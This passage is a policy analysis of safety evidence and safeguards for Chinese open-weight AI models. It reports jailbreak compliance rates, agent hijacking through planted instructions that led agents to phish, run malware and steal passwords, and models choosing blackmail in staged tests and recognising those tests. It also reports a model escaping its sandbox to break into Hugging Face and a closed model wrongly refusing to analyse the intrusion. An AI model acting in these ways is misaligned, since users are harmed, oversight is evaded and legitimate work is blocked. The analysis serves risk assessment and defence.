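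K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. This finding is about refusals, so it doesn't depend on how well K3 performed the tasks. It is narrow because the institutes tested only hacking and gave no refusal rate. Security professionals give models much the same tasks for legitimate reasons, so a developer might allow some of this work on purpose. Allowing a complete attack on a company network without any check on who is asking is harder to defend.

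Moonshot later trained K3.1 Pro without cybersecurity data, a change that addressed what the model could do rather than what it would refuse to do. The company's internal test suggests that the effect was modest.

### DeepSeek's compliance with malicious instructions

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, has the clearest numbers on refusals. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the revised R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4).

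In a jailbreak, a user phrases a harmful request to get around a model's training to refuse. CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's instructions. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on the American frontier models. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' passwords.

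The twelvefold ratio is less informative than the jailbreak result because CAISI's summary doesn't include the underlying rates, which a company would want to know before letting an agent read its email. If the ratio compares average rates, American agents followed the malicious instructions at most about 8% of the time, since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100%. But the American and DeepSeek rates could have been 8% and 96%, or 1% and 12%.

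Jailbreaking mainly endangers third parties, because the user is the one who wants the harm, whereas hijacking endangers the user. Users therefore have good reason to avoid a model that attackers can easily hijack, or to restrict what it can access. This makes the hijacking result a stronger reason for companies to avoid DeepSeek's models than for governments to worry about their publication.

CAISI's political role is a reason for some caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by how the results were presented. The concern applies less to the K3 assessment because a British institute took part.

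The results are also more than a year old and don't cover DeepSeek's latest model, V4, so they can't show whether it is equally easy to jailbreak or hijack.

### A small audit of K3

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on matters that the government institutes had left out, such as honesty and refusals. The audit is the work of one person at Anzen Research, published two weeks after the weights. Its main finding is that K3's results depend heavily on how one runs it. Agarwal used K3 once through Moonshot's own service, with reasoning switched on and the company's filter active, and once through another host, with reasoning off and no filter:

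| Test | Moonshot's service | Another host, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |
| Honesty score (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refuses unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's filter for K3 blocked most harmless requests along with the unsafe ones. The launch post and model card don't mention this safeguard, and people who download the weights don't get it. Without the filter, K3 still refused most unsafe requests and few harmless ones.

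This seems to conflict with the government institutes' finding that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from hacking. K3 may refuse an openly harmful request but carry out a technical task whose purpose is less obvious. The institutes may also have had a different kind of access to the model. Neither report has enough detail to decide between these explanations.

Agarwal's table can't show what caused the differences, because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once. The audit is also inconsistent in places. Its main text gives a 4% blackmail rate for Moonshot's service, but its list of runs gives 22 to 26% as the spread between the two set-ups.

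The blackmail test is also limited because it puts the model in an invented situation where blackmail would serve its goals, and the model may not behave as it would in a real one. Agarwal read 100 of K3's answers by hand, and K3 stated in every one that the situation was a test. In more than half, it named Anthropic, whose researchers designed the test. Its low blackmail rate of 4% is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which almost never stated that it was being tested, chose blackmail in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 13 for GPT-4o and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two Chinese models differ so widely that the developer and the set-up evidently matter more than the country.

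On StrongREJECT, a standard set of forbidden requests scored from 0 (safe) to 1, K3 scored 0.048 and V4 Pro 0.032. GPT-4o scored 0.053 and Sonnet 4.6 did worst, at 0.203. These scores don't establish that the Chinese models are at least as hard to jailbreak as the American ones, because the test may have involved no jailbreaking technique. Agarwal used a fixed set of 313 prompts, which is the number of plain forbidden questions in StrongREJECT. Developers can also train their models to refuse well-known prompts. CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 comes from an older model under an actual attack, and V4 Pro's StrongREJECT score doesn't show that it would resist the same attack.

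### Knowledge that could help make biological weapons

The joint institutes' test of K3 didn't cover biology. Agarwal gave K3 the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. K3 answered 88.9% of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o.

K3 scored only four percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is two years older. The quiz has become too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. It is also a poor measure of how much K3 would help an attacker, because someone with a textbook could answer many of the questions, while making a pathogen takes practical skill, materials and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

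A better test would give laboratory tasks to people without training, let half of them use the model, and measure

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

The group working without the model should have internet access, so that the trial measures what the model adds to information anyone can find. Such trials are slow and expensive, and new versions of Kimi appear every three or four months. A quiz score of 88.9% doesn't show whether the uplift is large or almost zero.

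These scores can understate a model's knowledge when the hosting company filters its answers. Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% overall because Anthropic's safeguards blocked 757 of the questions, but it scored 65.1% on the rest. Moonshot's filter was stricter, and 93% of the questions got no answer. For an open-weight model, the unfiltered score is the relevant one, because an attacker can run the weights without the filter.

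Researchers who test closed models for this kind of knowledge can also lose access to them. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for prohibited biological use after the quiz questions had passed through its service. An advantage of publishing K3's weights is that outside researchers with enough hardware can test them without anyone's permission.

### Chinese origin or open weights?

Most of these comparisons are between Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones, so the models differ in both country of origin and openness. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight, helps to separate the two factors.

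Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in capability. In late 2025, the American model gpt-oss still did better than China's Kimi K2 Thinking on CAISI's hacking contests, but by June 2026 China's GLM-5.2 led the open models, and K3, also Chinese, then overtook it. Chinese open models now carry more risk of this kind mainly because they are more capable. An American open model as strong as K3 would have much the same abilities unless its developer had deliberately limited them.

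Refusals seem to depend more on the developer. CAISI's summary has no separate result for gpt-oss. But if the American models' 8% compliance with jailbroken requests is an average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32%, even if the other three refused everything. R1-0528 complied with 94%. An open-weight model can evidently resist common jailbreaks as published, though people can weaken its refusals by training it further.

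The contrast is sharpest in documentation, which is also what the Chinese labs could change most easily. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published a model card with safety tests. It had also trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what others might do with the weights. Moonshot has fewer staff and less compute than OpenAI, but running a standard set of harmful requests through K3 would cost almost nothing compared with training it.

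Political bias is more specific to China. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This bias matters to people who rely on the models' answers, but it has little to do with whether a model can help with an attack.

K2.5 has had little safety testing. Moonshot's paper reports a hacking benchmark but no refusal rates. CAISI tested K2.5's predecessor, K2 Thinking, for capabilities and censorship, and the joint test covered K3. K2.5 shares its early training with K2 Thinking, so its knowledge is probably similar, but refusals depend mostly on later training, which was different. Neither R1-0528's failures nor K3's results are a good guide to how K2.5 responds to harmful requests.

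## What becomes harder to control once weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The most promising remedies work before release, while the developer still has the only copy. Chip controls can't recall a published model and at most delay the next one, which helps if defenders use the extra months well.

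### Safeguards before and after release

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, survey the available safeguards. Most of those on a closed model belong to the provider's service and not to the model:

| Safeguard | On a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can leave the software out |
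| Monitoring and account bans | The provider sees the traffic and can cut off a customer | Nobody sees what people run on their own machines |
| Patches and withdrawal | The provider can replace the model or switch it off for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | The download includes them, but further training can remove them |
| Gaps in knowledge | The model never learned certain dangerous material | The gaps remain until someone fills them |

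Providers can withdraw a closed model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. When the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026, the company had no practical way to sort its cloud users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. OpenAI couldn't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way. People download it more than three million times a month, and they would still have their copies if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

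Trained refusals are easy to remove because they are a fairly small addition made late in training. A model learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens early in training, and the developer then trains it to withhold some of that knowledge. Further training can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge intact. Even harmless retraining, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can weaken refusals by accident. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

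The committee also describes an attack in late September and early October 2026, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have noticed and closed the account if the attacker used its own service, but no provider could have noticed if the attacker ran the weights privately.

Most users never alter the open model they download, so its refusals still prevent some casual misuse. They do little against someone prepared to spend a few thousand dollars to remove them. Some people conclude that refusals in open models are pointless. A contributor to Tech Policy Press replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

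### Making the weights themselves safer

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its training data, which would leave nothing for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons greatly reduced a model's knowledge of the subject, and that the model resisted retraining through thousands of updates to its weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

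One per cent of K3's estimated training compute is at most 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 140,000 hours on an H800 running at 40% of its peak speed. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, that costs $210,000 to $420,000, which Moonshot could afford. The true figure may be lower, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

The evidence on filtering is mixed, though. Casper and colleagues report that a version of it had little effect on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of knowledge, and poorly on narrow topics or on tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge from documents. O'Brien's filtered model answered questions about biological threats well when given a textbook or a scientific paper.

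Hacking is harder than biology to filter out of a model because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. When Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's hacking test fell by only about a tenth. A developer that wants to sell a first-rate coding model can't leave out much more data than that.

Other researchers have tried to train models so that later changes don't easily restore the dangerous behaviour. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack these methods, the best withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining, and ordinary refusal training fails within dozens. The more resistant methods also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost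 tens of dollars, presumably on models much smaller than K3. Tamper resistance can therefore make misuse harder, but so far not hard enough to stop a determined attacker.

### Testing, staged release and hosting

An attacker would use a version of an open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests, so tests on the version the developer plans to publish can miss what the attacker's version would do. A proper test includes altered copies of the model. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

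Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to require tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He admits that this would work only if China took part. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing models into the American market only if they pass. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, but a model that failed could still appear on a website outside the United States. China already makes developers submit models to its internet regulator, which checks them for forbidden content before they are offered to the public. Officials could extend that procedure to cover weapons risks.

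In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, looks for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did something like this with K3, and the British and American institutes published their hacking tests before the weights came out. But Moonshot had already promised a date for releasing the weights, and a test can't prevent a release unless the developer or a government is willing to stop it. Beijing's draft export rules would let it block releases, though it has promised to automatically approve open ones.

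There are also technical compromises between open and closed release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server or tying it to particular hardware. Most are far from practical for a large model. Software that runs an encrypted model without decrypting it can handle tens of millions of parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion.

K3's size is a partial safeguard, because the model doesn't fit on one standard server. The chips alone for two servers with eight H200s each would cost $320,000, even at a low price of $20,000 per chip. Renting the servers at the rates Denain and Wu assume for H800s would cost about $600 to $1,200 a day. These prices rule out most hobbyists, but a well-funded criminal gang could easily pay them. The safeguard will also weaken as chips gain memory and developers train smaller models on K3's answers.

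Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, which can check its customers, filter requests and close accounts. Moonshot could also require filters in the agreements that K3's licence makes large hosts sign. But hosts compete for customers, and the host used in Agarwal's audit applied no filter. A company that rents out bare servers has even less control, because it may know only that a customer is using sixteen chips.

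### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's launch, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft posted the full text on its blog as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic didn't, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

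The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue against a ban because open models let startups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and put pressure on prices. They compare the safety of open models to that of open-source software, which many people can check for faults. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that if a few companies run everything, a breach at one affects many users.

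Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the letter doesn't mention China. Many signatories have a financial stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and dozens of the others host models or build products on them. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells closed models.

Outside inspection has been useful. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. DePue could identify the chips behind K3 only because Moonshot had published the model's weights.

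The best example of open models helping defenders comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test escaped its environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security. A closed provider could have met the same need by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, but only if it had vetted Hugging Face before the attack.

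Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but he doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face case doesn't resolve this worry, because software defenders can fix a flaw in days and distribute the fix to everyone. Open models may well improve computer security on balance and still be too dangerous if they have advanced biological skills.

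### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

Parts of the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who opposed regulation stopped every attempt, and that K3 revived the effort. These are the main ideas:

| Measure | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Put more Chinese labs on the Entity List | The Commerce Department considered it in 2025 but didn't act |
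| Make American hosts guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | The White House considered an executive order but didn't issue it |
| Restrict transactions under emergency economic powers | Officials floated the idea after K3's launch |
| Bar Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | The House committees recommended it in November 2026 |
| Make companies disclose that they use Chinese models | The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing it in November 2026 |

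Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems. A bill described by ThePrint would stop federal agencies from buying or using any AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without an exemption. But the administration hadn't restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The threat of restrictions may be enough to deter some companies. Nvidia warned investors in August that new rules might limit its support for products built on Chinese models, Mint reported.

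An Entity List entry may restrict American access to a company's models less than its supporters hope. Z.ai is already on the list, but Hugging Face, an American company, could still use GLM-5.2. Axios' source, however, thought an entry would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

A ban on downloading weights would face legal doubts. A court might treat the download as an exempt transfer of information, as Harrell has suggested. The ban might also violate the First Amendment. The commentator polispandit (2026) recalls that the government gave up its 1990s attempt to control the export of encryption software after a court held that source code is protected speech. Weights may not get the same protection, because people write source code partly for others to read and nobody can read trillions of parameters. A court could still protect them because researchers publish and study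 them.

The government would find contracts easier to control. Interconnected names two tools that would apply to an American host's agreement with Moonshot: sanctions on Moonshot, and a rule that lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions with foreign adversaries. The government could also refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models.

Any rule restricting Chinese models must define what counts as one. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Such cases are already common. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah et al., 2026) found that 27 of the 46 models it examined in Nvidia's Nemotron family started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. A rule based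 on the publisher's nationality would allow all 27 because Nvidia is American, while a rule based on the original weights would forbid American companies to use them.

Restrictions on American businesses would also do little to prevent misuse. Amodei makes this point against a ban, arguing that cyberattacks and biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American companies. A ban could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers or keep a model with hidden faults out of a power grid, but attackers could still get the weights.

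### What chip controls can and can't do

Chip controls have no effect on copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. They could reduce the risk from later models by making it harder for Chinese labs to train them. Amodei, who supports the controls mainly to limit the power of authoritarian governments, calls this an indirect benefit.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in 2023 why such a delay can't last. As AI developers learn to use compute more efficiently, two things happen at once. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. Developers who already had that ability can train something better with the same compute, which they call the performance effect. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after *t* years

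compute needed for today's ability = C ÷ 3ᵗ,

effective compute from a fixed budget B = B × 3ᵗ.

If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years without buying more chips. By then the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and everyone else gets them later. Distillation and new chips shorten the delay.

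Publishing weights speeds up the access effect enormously, because other people no longer have to train the model at all. K3's training took an estimated 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Processing 100 million tokens, the limit for one attempt in the government institutes' network test, takes

2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or between a 500,000th and a millionth of that. Export controls can plausibly keep a lab from getting thousands of chips for training. They can't keep every attacker in the world from renting sixteen.

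Export controls can affect the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and in an open one. For hacking, that lag has recently been short. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for hacking is only slightly longer, at six to seven months.

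### Four months or twelve

Suppose a closed lab finds that its new model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. It takes a month to confirm this and give the software's makers access. They need two more months to find and fix the worst flaws. After that, the share of computers without the fixes halves every *h* months. If an equally capable open model appears after a lag of *L* months, the share still exposed is

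2^(−(L − 3) ÷ h).

The three-month preparation and both halving times below are assumptions. Phones and browsers update themselves, so they may be faster, while hospitals and factories are often slower.

| Lag | Time to install the fixes | Still exposed if h = 2 months | Still exposed if h = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 71% | 89% |
| 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 59% | 84% |
| 7 months | 4 months | 25% | 63% |
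| 12 months | 9 months | 4% | 35% |

Makers can fix their products within a four-month lag, but most users won't have installed the fixes by then. If the lag is twelve months, most users will have installed them, and operators of old equipment will have time to replace some of it or disconnect it from the internet.

The middle rows show what the chip controls might contribute. If the controls account for 2.5 months of a seven-month lag, the lag would be 4.5 months without them. They then cut the share of exposed computers from 59% to 25% with quick patching, but only from 84% to 63% with slow patching. In this example, faster patching would do more than the controls if patching starts out slow. At a lag of 4.5 months, reducing *h* from six months to two lowers the share by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the controls.

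In biology, a four-month lag would be enough to test the closed model carefully and warn companies that make DNA to order, so they could screen customers better. Twelve months might also allow a controlled trial of whether the model helps untrained people in a laboratory. Neither is long enough to develop, produce and distribute vaccines against threats nobody has identified yet. For dangerous biological knowledge, filtering the training data and stopping an unsafe release therefore matter more than gaining a few months.

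Any lag gives defenders time to prepare only if they know what is coming. The closed lab therefore has to look for dangerous abilities, report them, and let the people who maintain important software use the model early.

The relevant lag also ends when a developer in any country releases the first sufficiently capable open model. The House committees want the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative to the Chinese models, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI already publish weights. If one of them is first to release a model as good at hacking as Moonshot's next one, limiting Moonshot's chips will have gained defenders no time.
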